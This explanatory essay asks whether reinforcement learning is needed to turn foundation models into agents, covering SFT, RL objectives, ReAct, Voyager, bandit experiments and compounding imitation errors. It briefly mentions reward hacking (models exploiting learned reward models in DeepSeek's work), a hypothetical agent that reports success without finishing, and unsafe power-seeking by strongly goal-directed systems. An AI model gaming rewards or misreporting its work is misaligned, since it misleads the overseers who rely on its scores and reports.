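# Whether reinforcement learning is needed to turn foundation models into agents

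## What the question asks

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers first train on a large and varied set of data, mostly by having it predict that data, and then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models for language. An agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it finishes a task. Since about 2023, developers have been turning foundation models into agents that write software, browse the web and operate computers. Many do this partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, a person or a program scores its attempts, and training makes the higher-scored actions more likely.

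*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, calls RL "the critical mechanism" for turning a model's static abilities into robust agentic behaviour. In the same month, Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, released two small coding agents made with no RL stage of their own, and the larger one scored about as well as a model many times its size. The survey's claim and Olmedo's result can both be true, because "needed" and "agentic" can each mean several things.

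### Prediction, and the loop around it

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of tokens and adjust its parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model is called a base model. To generate text, a program samples one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

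Zhang and colleagues describe pretraining as behaviour cloning, the roboticists' term for learning to copy recorded behaviour. The label fits because the model learns to produce what people wrote, without ever attempting a task and succeeding or failing at it. A base model given a bug report may well continue it with a second bug report.

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) defines a large language model (LLM) agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the engineering details of that loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine.

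Suppose a user types, "The date filter drops the last day of the month. Fix it." The program around the model, called the scaffold, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder, and the user's message. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a tool call. Here it outputs a tool call, such as a command that prints the file containing the filter. The scaffold runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model next outputs an edit to the file, then a command that runs the tests. Two tests fail, the scaffold adds the error messages to the prompt, and the model outputs another edit. The loop stops when the model outputs a message, such as "I fixed the filter", instead of a tool call.

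Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, which can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one query. The scaffold therefore has to replace the history with a shorter version from time to time.

The model only emits text, and an ordinary program carries out every operation on the files. Nothing in the loop depends on how developers trained the model. Any model that can produce a well-formed tool call can therefore be an agent in Willison's sense, though it may well perform badly.

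### Two things that "agentic" can mean

People who call one model more agentic than another often mean that it is more competent at long tasks. For example, it fixes more bugs, including ones that take fifty steps. They can also mean that it is more goal-directed, so it keeps working towards an outcome as circumstances change. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measures it against what the model's own abilities would allow rather than a perfect score.

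Two models might both fail to fix the date filter for different reasons. One understands the programming language poorly, but it reads every relevant file and reruns the tests after each edit. The other can easily find the fault when given only that task, but as part of the larger job it glances at one file and reports success. They have the same competence score but differ in goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues saw something like the second case in a simulated block-building task, where most models estimated a block's height reasonably well on its own but much worse as part of building a tower. Lack of skill can also be mistaken for lack of a goal. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns, an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill.

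RL could be necessary for competence and irrelevant to goal-directedness, or the reverse. Coding benchmarks measure competence, but much of the worry about dangerous agents concerns goal-directedness because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an AI system has to be strongly goal-directed before it will use unsafe means to reach a distant end.

### Four kinds of further training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues prediction training on chosen examples. Developers collect pairs of a prompt *x* and a good response *y*, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

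$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where *D* is the set of examples and π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to response *y*. For an agent, the example is usually a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task with its observations, actions and outcome.

The RL objective in the same notation is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

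and the important change is in the subscript. In SFT somebody else wrote *y*. In RL the model wrote it, and *r* is the score that it earned. SFT needs a demonstrator, in other words, and RL needs a judge. Developers use three main kinds of RL on language models, and they differ in who judges and in how much happens before the verdict.

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, and this reward model scores the main model's responses during RL. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), developers now use RLHF mainly to shape a model's manner, including its tone, the length of its responses and how well it avoids offence. Some developers have another AI model compare the responses instead of people. In either case, the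 main model receives one prompt, writes one response and gets one score.

RL with verifiable rewards replaces the learned judge with a check that a program can carry out. The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers trained a base model, without SFT, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran submitted code against test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right markers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The researchers avoided learned reward models at this stage because they had seen models exploit such rewards by earning high scores in unintended ways.

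None of this is yet training in the agent loop. The DeepSeek model can write a very long answer, but it doesn't see the result of any action before it finishes. In multi-turn RL it does. The model acts, the environment changes, the model sees some of the change, and it acts again. Zhang and colleagues give the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right]$$

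Here *T* is the number of steps in a trajectory, and *r_t* is the reward at step *t*, which depends on the model's action and on the state of the world at that step (for example, the files, only a few of which the model has read). The average is over trajectories that the model produces, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *T* = 1, the formula reduces to the single-response case. For the date filter, the last reward might be 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, perhaps with smaller rewards for progress. Without those smaller rewards, training has only one score for all forty actions, which makes it hard to tell which actions helped.

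Developers combine these methods. The finished DeepSeek-R1 model, as opposed to the experiment above, was trained with SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL, then more SFT, then a second round of RL that used both verifiable rewards and learned reward models.

### Three senses of "needed"

On the weakest reading, the question is whether a working agent is *possible* without an RL stage. A more demanding reading is whether such an agent is *competitive* with RL-trained agents in capability and cost. The strictest reading requires a *clean history*, meaning that no RL was used to train the agent, the models that taught it, or the models whose writing ended up in its training data.

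Which reading matters depends on who is asking. A company choosing a training recipe wants to know whether an agent trained without RL can be competitive. Anyone who worries about how reward affects a model's goals has reason to ask whether RL was used anywhere in the model's history, including in training its teachers, because a student that imitates an RL-trained teacher might copy what the teacher learned from reward.

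An experiment with a language model trained on old text shows that an agent can be built without RL and still be far from competitive. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a base model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931 so that it had almost no exposure to the modern world, let alone to software. Given some Python examples in its prompt, it could write new programs only if they were one-liners or slight variations on the examples. The developer ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, then fine-tuned this base model on 100,000 software-repair trajectories, using only SFT. The resulting model could read files, edit code and fix some real bugs. It solved 4.48% of the tasks, or about 20 of 446, on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects.

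Olmedo's mini-coder does better on competitiveness, but its history is doubtful. He ran Alibaba's coding model Qwen 3 Coder 30B on software tasks to collect 400,000 trajectories, then used SFT to train much smaller models on them. On SWE-bench Verified, with the agent restricted to shell commands, his 4-billion-parameter model solved 26.8% of the tasks, compared with 4.0% for the chat model he started from and 26.0% for OpenAI's far larger gpt-oss-120b. That was clearly competitive for a model of its size in September 2025.

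But the teacher solved 33.2%, more than the student did. Olmedo could skip the RL stage because a stronger agent already existed to supply the demonstrations. A developer trying to build the world's strongest agent has no such teacher. The student is also free of RL only to the extent that the two Alibaba models behind it are. DeepSeek's own small models show the dependence on RL more clearly. The company distilled them from DeepSeek-R1 by training them on its outputs, so whatever they learned of its reasoning came from a model trained with RL.

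### Why a clean history is hard to find

Testing whether RL is needed is difficult because most chat models have already had some RL by the time they are released, if only RLHF. An experiment that starts from one of these models, or uses demonstrations collected from one, therefore already involves RL. Starting from a base model pretrained only on web text from before 2022 almost avoids this problem, but later web text can include the output of RL-trained models.

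It no longer quite works, because base models learn from the web and chat models now write a good deal of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining, and is corrected for the error rates of AI-text detectors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. Using only well-connected sites reduces the exposure but doesn't end it, since the share was 11.6% for the most central group of domains and 27.5% for the most peripheral.

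DeepSeek's researchers say they did not intentionally add synthetic text to their base model's pretraining data, but they found that it included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Their well-known demonstration of RL "from scratch" therefore started from a model that had probably been trained on text from other companies' RL-trained models.

Visokay and colleagues' figures show that recent web data is contaminated with chatbot text, but they are weak evidence that this contamination makes models more agentic. The figures count pages rather than words, so a page that someone lightly polished with a chatbot counts in full. The chatbot text may also be holiday tips rather than a record of an agent repairing code.

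Training on old text is one way to avoid this problem, but the 1930 model shows how hard it is to keep avoiding it in later training. To turn their base model into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on material from period sources such as cookery books and letter-writing guides. It still didn't follow instructions well enough, so they had it answer prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and trained it towards the preferred ones by online direct preference optimization, a method that learns from such comparisons without a separate reward model. This counts as RL on the definition above, and talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*, also calls it RL. Levine and colleagues concede that the feedback pulled the model towards modern habits. After RL, an earlier, smaller version gave its answers as listicles.

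The coding version skipped that stage because ricdomolm started from the base model. But a modern model almost certainly wrote its 100,000 trajectories, since nobody writes that many by hand, and the model card doesn't name that model.

One result hints at which route matters more. ricdomolm trained a companion model with a web-trained base on the same trajectories, and it solved 5.75% of the tasks, against 4.48% for the 1930 model. Replacing the modern web with pre-1931 print lowered the score by little more than a point. If that held for stronger models, most of RL's influence on an agent would come through its teacher, and cleaning up the pretraining text would do little to remove it. But both scores are so close to zero that the gap could easily widen in a better model. A proper test would need old text and a large stock of trajectories from people, or from models trained without RL.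 Zhang and colleagues report that good demonstrations are already hard to obtain in sufficient quantity for ordinary SFT.

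## Agents made by prompting a model inside a program

A developer can make an agent without training anything, by prompting an existing model and running it in a loop. If such agents were good enough, nobody would need RL to build one. They work, but unevenly, and most of them use a model that had already been trained with some RL.

### Thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the pattern that AutoGPT and many other agents reused. The prompt contains a few worked examples of a person solving similar tasks, followed by the new task. Each example repeats a cycle of a thought in plain English, an action, and an observation that gives the action's result. The most probable continuation of such a prompt is another thought and another action, so a model can produce them with no training beyond prediction. The scaffold then supplies the action's real result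 as the next observation.

In one worked example, the agent must find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. It can search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. Its first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find where the eastern sector extends, and then find that area's elevation. The search returns a one-line definition of the orogeny. Looking up "eastern sector" returns a sentence that mentions the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a note that the name covers two regions, so the agent searches for the one in the United States, finds a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and finishes with that answer.

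Yao and colleagues describe this as enlarging the agent's set of actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action from *L* that changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. But it stays in the prompt, so it can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

They tested the method mainly on PaLM-540B, a large Google model whose parameters they left unchanged. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, PaLM completed 71% of 134 unfamiliar games with the best of six prompts and averaged 57% across all six. When the thoughts were removed from the prompts, the best one reached 45%. BUTLER, an agent that learned by imitating 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of chore, reached 37%.

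In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. PaLM, prompted with a single worked example, succeeded 40.0% of the time. An agent trained to imitate 1,012 human trajectories succeeded 29.1% of the time, and one that was also trained with RL succeeded 28.7% of the time. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time. Prompting beat RL here, but Yao and colleagues took the RL agent's score from earlier work and didn't try RL on PaLM itself. The result shows how much PaLM, a very large model, had already learned about shopping, but it leaves open how much RL would have improved it.

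ReAct did less well on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. It answered 27.4% correctly, while PaLM answered 29.4% by reasoning from memory without access to Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's failed attempts and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning. In these, the model often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Another 23% failed because a search returned nothing useful and the model couldn't recover.

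*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the new task, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. Yao and colleagues did give PaLM separate examples for each of ALFWorld's six types of chore, so the prompt always included solved cases of the same type. If the critique is right, much of what looks like planning is closer to adapting a similar example, and the agent should do much worse on tasks for which nobody has written one.

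### AutoGPT and Voyager

AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, was an attempt to avoid that need for demonstrations. The user gives it a broad goal, GPT-4 splits the goal into subgoals, and the program runs a ReAct-style loop for each one.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, tested agents of this kind in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials to craft better and better tools. They compared their own system, Voyager, with versions of AutoGPT and ReAct that they had to write for the game themselves, so the results may favor Voyager. In three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting, ReAct never made even a wooden tool. AutoGPT made iron tools in every run, after 135 rounds on average, but never diamond ones. It also failed all four unfamiliar crafting tasks it was given in a new world.

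Voyager also runs on GPT-4, with a much more elaborate scaffold. One prompt asks GPT-4 to propose a next task that suits the agent's surroundings and inventory. Another asks it to write a program that carries out the task. The scaffold runs the program in the game and returns any errors, along with messages such as one saying that the agent needs two more planks, and GPT-4 revises the code. A separate GPT-4 query then judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the scaffold saves the program in a library, where later programs can call it. If the task is still incomplete after four rounds of revision, the agent moves on to another task.

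Like RL, this is a form of learning from success, but Voyager stores what it learns as code in the library and never changes the model's parameters. Voyager reached iron tools in 21 rounds on average and found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the alternatives. It completed all four unfamiliar tasks in every attempt.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the scaffold to see which mattered. Removing the query that judges success cut the number of items found by 73%, and choosing tasks at random cut it by 93%. The model mattered too, since Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

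Even so, Voyager made a diamond tool in only one run out of three. GPT-4 sometimes proposed items that don't exist in the game, such as a copper sword, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The judging query also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence of a dead spider. Voyager didn't have to process images or control movement directly, because the scaffold described the game in text and provided ready-made commands for movement and crafting. Somebody would have to build an equivalent scaffold for each new kind of work.

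### How much RL was already in the model

Wang and colleagues built Voyager on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which had both already been through RLHF. Voyager therefore shows that an agent can work without RL on agent tasks, but leaves open whether it needs RL of some other kind. The same problem affects most prompted agents from 2023 onwards. RLHF trains a model to follow instructions, and a scaffold full of instructions depends on that ability.

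The original ReAct experiments largely avoid this objection. Yao and colleagues don't say outright that PaLM was a base model, but they suggest that a version of GPT-3 may have beaten it because that version was instruction-tuned, which implies that PaLM wasn't. PaLM also came out in April 2022, before ChatGPT and the spread of chatbot text across the web, and people wrote the worked examples by hand. ReAct on PaLM is about as close as one can hope to get to an agent with no RL in its history, and it could shop and do simulated chores tolerably well.

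With the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld games, compared with PaLM's 70.9%. This difference is smaller than the gain PaLM got from adding thoughts to the prompt. It also doesn't show what RL contributes, because the two models differ in many other ways and developers can do instruction tuning with SFT alone.

A cleaner test would hold the scaffold fixed and compare a model that had little RL with one that had much more. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), which reports OpenAI's tests of the model before release, comes close to this. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and after pretraining it was trained mainly with SFT and RLHF, along with some new supervision techniques. OpenAI compared it with o1, which was pretrained at a smaller scale but had large-scale RL on reasoning, and with deep research. Deep research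 runs on an early version of the reasoning model o3 optimised for web browsing (*Deep Research System Card*, OpenAI, 2025).

GPT-4.5's results against o1 are mixed. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the two models used the same scaffold and each won at least a bronze medal in 11% of the competitions. On SWE-Lancer, which consists of real freelance programming jobs, GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1. The evaluation organisation METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 with a scaffold designed for o1, and placed it between o1 and the older GPT-4o.

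Deep research scored far higher than GPT-4.5 on most of the agent tasks. It solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified, against 38% for GPT-4.5, and about 46% of the coding part of SWE-Lancer, against 20%. On a set of tasks such as setting up a working model server, it scored 78% and GPT-4.5 scored 40%. The exception was MLE-bench, where both scored 11%, though in different scaffolds.

GPT-4.5 is so large that too little pretraining probably doesn't explain these gaps. But deep research differs from GPT-4.5 in its underlying model and its other training data as well as in RL, so OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the lead came from RL. They do suggest that a bigger model with RLHF and a good scaffold was not enough to replace whatever OpenAI had done to deep research.

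### Greediness, and knowing without doing

Benchmarks like these show that prompted models fail, but not how. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a much simpler task, the multi-armed bandit. The model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons, each with its own unknown average payout. It has to use some presses to find the best button and the rest to earn from it. The prompt lists every earlier press and its reward.

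The models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, tended to settle too early on the best button they had found so far, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of them on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten presses. When the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, all three tried about 25% of the buttons.

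The smallest model also had a frequency bias: it tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in the prompt, even if the reward was low. Schmied and colleagues gave it made-up histories in which one button recurred up to 100 times, and it chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The largest model did so 14% of the time, though it was still greedy. Copying the most common item in a list is a natural mistake for a system trained to continue text, and Schmied and colleagues suggest that prediction training may partly cause the bias.

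They asked the largest model to use the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard solution to bandit problems. UCB scores each button by its average payout so far plus an uncertainty bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often, then picks the button with the highest score. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time. Yet in about 64% of the cases where its working was correct, it pressed the best button it had already tried, even though it had calculated that an untried one scored highest.

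This gap between knowing and doing is a lack of goal-directedness in Everitt and colleagues' sense, since the model had the ability but didn't apply it to the goal. A better scaffold can sometimes compensate for it. When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button once at the start, performance improved greatly.

They also tried RL on the two smaller models, with the payouts as reward and a penalty for invalid answers. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. In histories with few repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time instead of 70%, but it still strongly favored a button that recurred many times. An extra reward for trying each new button raised the share it explored from 50% to 70%. RL also helped in noughts and crosses, where the model went from losing nearly every game against a strong search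 program to drawing.

RL did not fully solve the problem, however, and SFT worked better here. SFT on 32,000 games played by UCB brought the smallest model roughly level with UCB itself. A developer who has an expert to copy may do better by copying it. Mathematicians have already developed such an expert algorithm for bandits, but nobody has an equivalent for repairing software.

### From bandits to Atari

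*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) studied similar failures in bandits and in richer environments. In the bandits, the wording of the prompt made a large difference. Models told to maximise reward by pulling the best arm often settled early on a poor one, but they explored more when told to maximise it by *finding out* which arm was best. With the second wording, GPT-4 kept up with standard algorithms when two arms' chances of paying out differed by at least 0.4, but struggled when they differed by 0.2.

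In a five-by-five grid, the models easily walked to a reward at a known position. When the reward was hidden and moved between episodes, they kept returning to squares they had already checked, even when prompted to use their record of past positions. An RL-trained agent with a memory started out worse but eventually solved the task.

For the hardest test, they gave GPT-4o screenshots from seven Atari games in which rewards are rare, with no instructions beyond a list of possible moves and a request to beat the game. They compared its scores with those of Rainbow, an RL agent that learns each game from scratch. Five of the games show the range of results:

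| Game | GPT-4o, no training | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

GPT-4o started with an advantage in some games. In Freeway, it recognised that the character had to cross the road, which Rainbow could discover only by trial and error. But after 25 million steps, Rainbow was ahead in all seven games. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly identified that it needed to fetch a key but couldn't time the jumps to reach it. In Venture, it failed to find its own character on the screen.

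Sasso and colleagues also call this a knowing-doing gap, but it differs from the one in the bandit tasks. Pressing a coloured button takes no skill, so a model that names the right button and presses another has chosen badly, whereas a model that mistimes a jump may choose well but lack the control to carry it out. Practice with feedback could help with both problems, but a scaffold with a ready-made "jump to the ledge" command would fix only the lack of control. The newest model in these tests is GPT-4o, which is now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

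### The 2023 argument over which route would win

Before most of this evidence existed, several people working on AI safety argued about whether agents would come mainly from scaffolds or from training.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, expected language models to do their best work in steps that people could follow, by reasoning in writing, breaking tasks into parts and using tools much as people do. He was willing to bet that the advantage of reasoning over snap answers, and of tools over reasoning alone, would grow. He expected end-to-end training, which rewards a model only for the outcome of a whole task, to make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than the difference RLHF makes.

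Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about AI strategy, was more concerned with which route was safer. He argued that if an agent's ability to pursue goals comes from its scaffold, its designers can read how the parts fit together, whereas fine-tuning hides that structure in the model's parameters. He expected developers to combine the two approaches. He also acknowledged that the "bitter lesson" was an awkward precedent. This is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat structure designed by hand.

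Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, thought RL training would beat hand-designed structure. He said that AutoGPT didn't work and that he knew of no task, except contrived ones, on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt. He expected companies to train models by RL in complicated, game-like environments until they could plan over long periods, with a simple scaffold that contributed little. Another participant offered Voyager as a counterexample and argued that, because training is expensive, somebody will get a clumsy scaffold working for many tasks long before anyone trains a model to do them. Habryka accepted Voyager as a good example but suspected that such systems existed partly because only OpenAI could train GPT-4.

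Habryka's forecast has held up better on how companies build agents. For deep research, OpenAI optimised the model for browsing instead of wrapping an ordinary chat model in a more elaborate program. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes deep research's successor as a new "agentic model" in the o3 family that uses a browser and a terminal. The Codex scaffold, as Bolin describes it, is also closer to Habryka's simple loop than to Voyager, because it mainly assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls and shortens the history.

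Christiano was right that written reasoning and tools would matter more over time, and today's agents still use browsers and terminals made for people. But his guess that end-to-end training would add little is hard to reconcile with deep research's lead over GPT-4.5, even allowing for the other differences between them. He also doubted that prompting alone would stay competitive. He preferred to use reasoning and decomposition to get better results, then train the model on those results with RL that judged each step by whether it looked sensible, not by the outcome of the whole task. DeepSeek's researchers did nearly the opposite when they applied RL directly to a base model, because they rewarded the final answer and the format, not whether the steps in between looked sensible.

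## Why a model trained to predict can act badly

Prompted agents often get stuck, settle too early on one option, or fail to act on their own conclusions. Better models may well fail in these ways less often. But some of these failures come from using predictions as actions, and they could remain even in a model that predicted its training data perfectly.

### Training without consequences

Pretraining uses text that somebody has already written. For a passage of *n* tokens, it minimises

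$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

During training, the model predicts each word from the words that precede it in the passage. When it favours the wrong word, training penalises the mistake, but the next prediction still uses the actual word from the passage. The model's choice at one position therefore never changes the text it sees at the next, and training never rewards a choice for what it makes possible later.

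Suppose a training passage records a programmer fixing a faulty date filter, and the next words are "run the tests". Training to predict makes those words more likely because the programmer wrote them. It would do the same for "delete the tests" if the programmer had written that, even if the repair then failed. RL would favour whichever words tended to lead to a working filter.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the term consequence-blindness for a model's failure to consider the effects of its decisions. Prediction training encourages this failure. If a model could influence the passages it had to predict, it would score best by making them trivial to predict, for example by having one word repeat forever. Pretraining never rewards this because the model can't influence the passages. Some AI safety writers go further and infer that prediction training gives a model little reason to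 seek power, though this inference concerns goals more than competence.

A consequence-blind model can still prepare for future tokens. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which the computation at each token produces internal results that computations at later tokens can use. Training adjusts the computation at each token partly to reduce prediction errors at later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured the effect of these adjustments by comparing ordinary training with a version that blocks them.

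The first test used an artificial task in which each answer was a sum of ten values that the model could compute in advance, one at a time, but could hardly compute all at once. The ordinary model's error was 0.007. With the adjustments blocked, the error was 1.26, the same as for a model that always answers zero. On natural text, blocking them made little difference to small models like GPT-2, but more to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A large language model may therefore do a fair amount of computation for words it hasn't reached yet. But pretraining doesn't teach it to choose a word because of what will follow from it.

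### How small errors add up

Once a scaffold carries out the model's actions, those actions determine what the model sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how this affects a learner that copies an expert. Suppose the task has *T* steps, and the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be ε*T*. But a mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never got into, where it has no example to copy and is more likely to go wrong again. In the worst case, the expected number of spoiled steps grows on the order of ε*T*².

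*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). If the learner is completely lost from then on, it wastes the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\min(T,\;\varepsilon T^2)$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and that mistake spoils every step from then on, it will waste an average of about 7 steps in a 40-step task and about 25 in an 80-step task. Doubling the length of the task makes the loss about three and a half times as large. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the loss would only double, from 0.4 steps to 0.8.

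One remedy is to teach the learner what to do after its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed an algorithm for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first copies some expert demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process, so the learner also gets examples of how to recover from its mistakes.

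In their analysis, the extra loss is now at most about *u*ε*T*, where ε is the error rate in situations that the learner reaches itself and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action could add if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover within a few steps, as after a bad edit to the date filter, *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, as deleting the only copy of a database might, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound grows quadratically, as before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids this quadratic growth, even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

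Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, where the expert was a person, and on Super Mario Bros., where it was a near-optimal planning program. DAgger beat earlier imitation methods on both. Roboticists still use it, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. These errors can be even worse in robotics, where actions such as turning a wheel vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks in which an early error grows by a factor of at least 17/16 per step, or roughly tenfold over 40 steps, until it reaches a threshold.

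Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the result for continuous actions doesn't apply to them directly. The quadratic result is also a worst case. It assumes that the learner can't recover from a mistake, but the web contains many examples of people correcting their mistakes, and a model trained on it will be familiar with failed tests. The ReAct agent, for example, recovered from its unhelpful search for "High Plains". In other attempts it got stuck in repetitive loops, as one would expect if its earlier steps had produced a prompt unlike anything a person would write.

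A better model also has a smaller ε, and if ε is small enough, even ε*T*² is tolerable. Compounding error makes pure imitation harder to use for long tasks, but I don't expect it to rule imitation out.

### Taking one's own guess as evidence

A model can also treat its own action as evidence about something it never observed, and this problem doesn't shrink as the model improves. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls it auto-suggestive delusion, and *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) illustrates it with a stock trader.

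The trader has private information about whether a price is about to rise or fall. She buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. A model learns from records of her trades, which leave out the private information. The records contain only two kinds of story: she bought and made a profit, or she sold and made a profit. If rises and falls are equally common, the model correctly predicts that she will buy half the time. It also correctly predicts that a profit will follow whatever she does, because her buying shows that the price is about to rise:

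$$P(\text{rise}\mid\text{buy})=\frac{P(\text{buy}\mid\text{rise})\,P(\text{rise})}{P(\text{buy})}=\frac{1\times\frac12}{\frac12}=1$$

Now a scaffold uses the model as a trader. The model outputs "buy" or "sell" with equal probability. Because the choice is random, a purchase gives no information about the price, and the chance of a rise is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues write this as *P*(rise | do(buy)) = 1/2, where "do" marks an action that came from outside the process that produced the data. But once the model outputs "buy", the word becomes part of its prompt. In the training data that word always came before a profit, so the model predicts a profit with certainty.

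Similarly, a model writing ordinary text can treat its own guess as evidence. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so once the name is in the prompt, it becomes evidence that Maxwell is the author, and the model repeats the claim with more confidence. A coding agent could make the same mistake if it writes "the fault is in the date parser" before opening the file.

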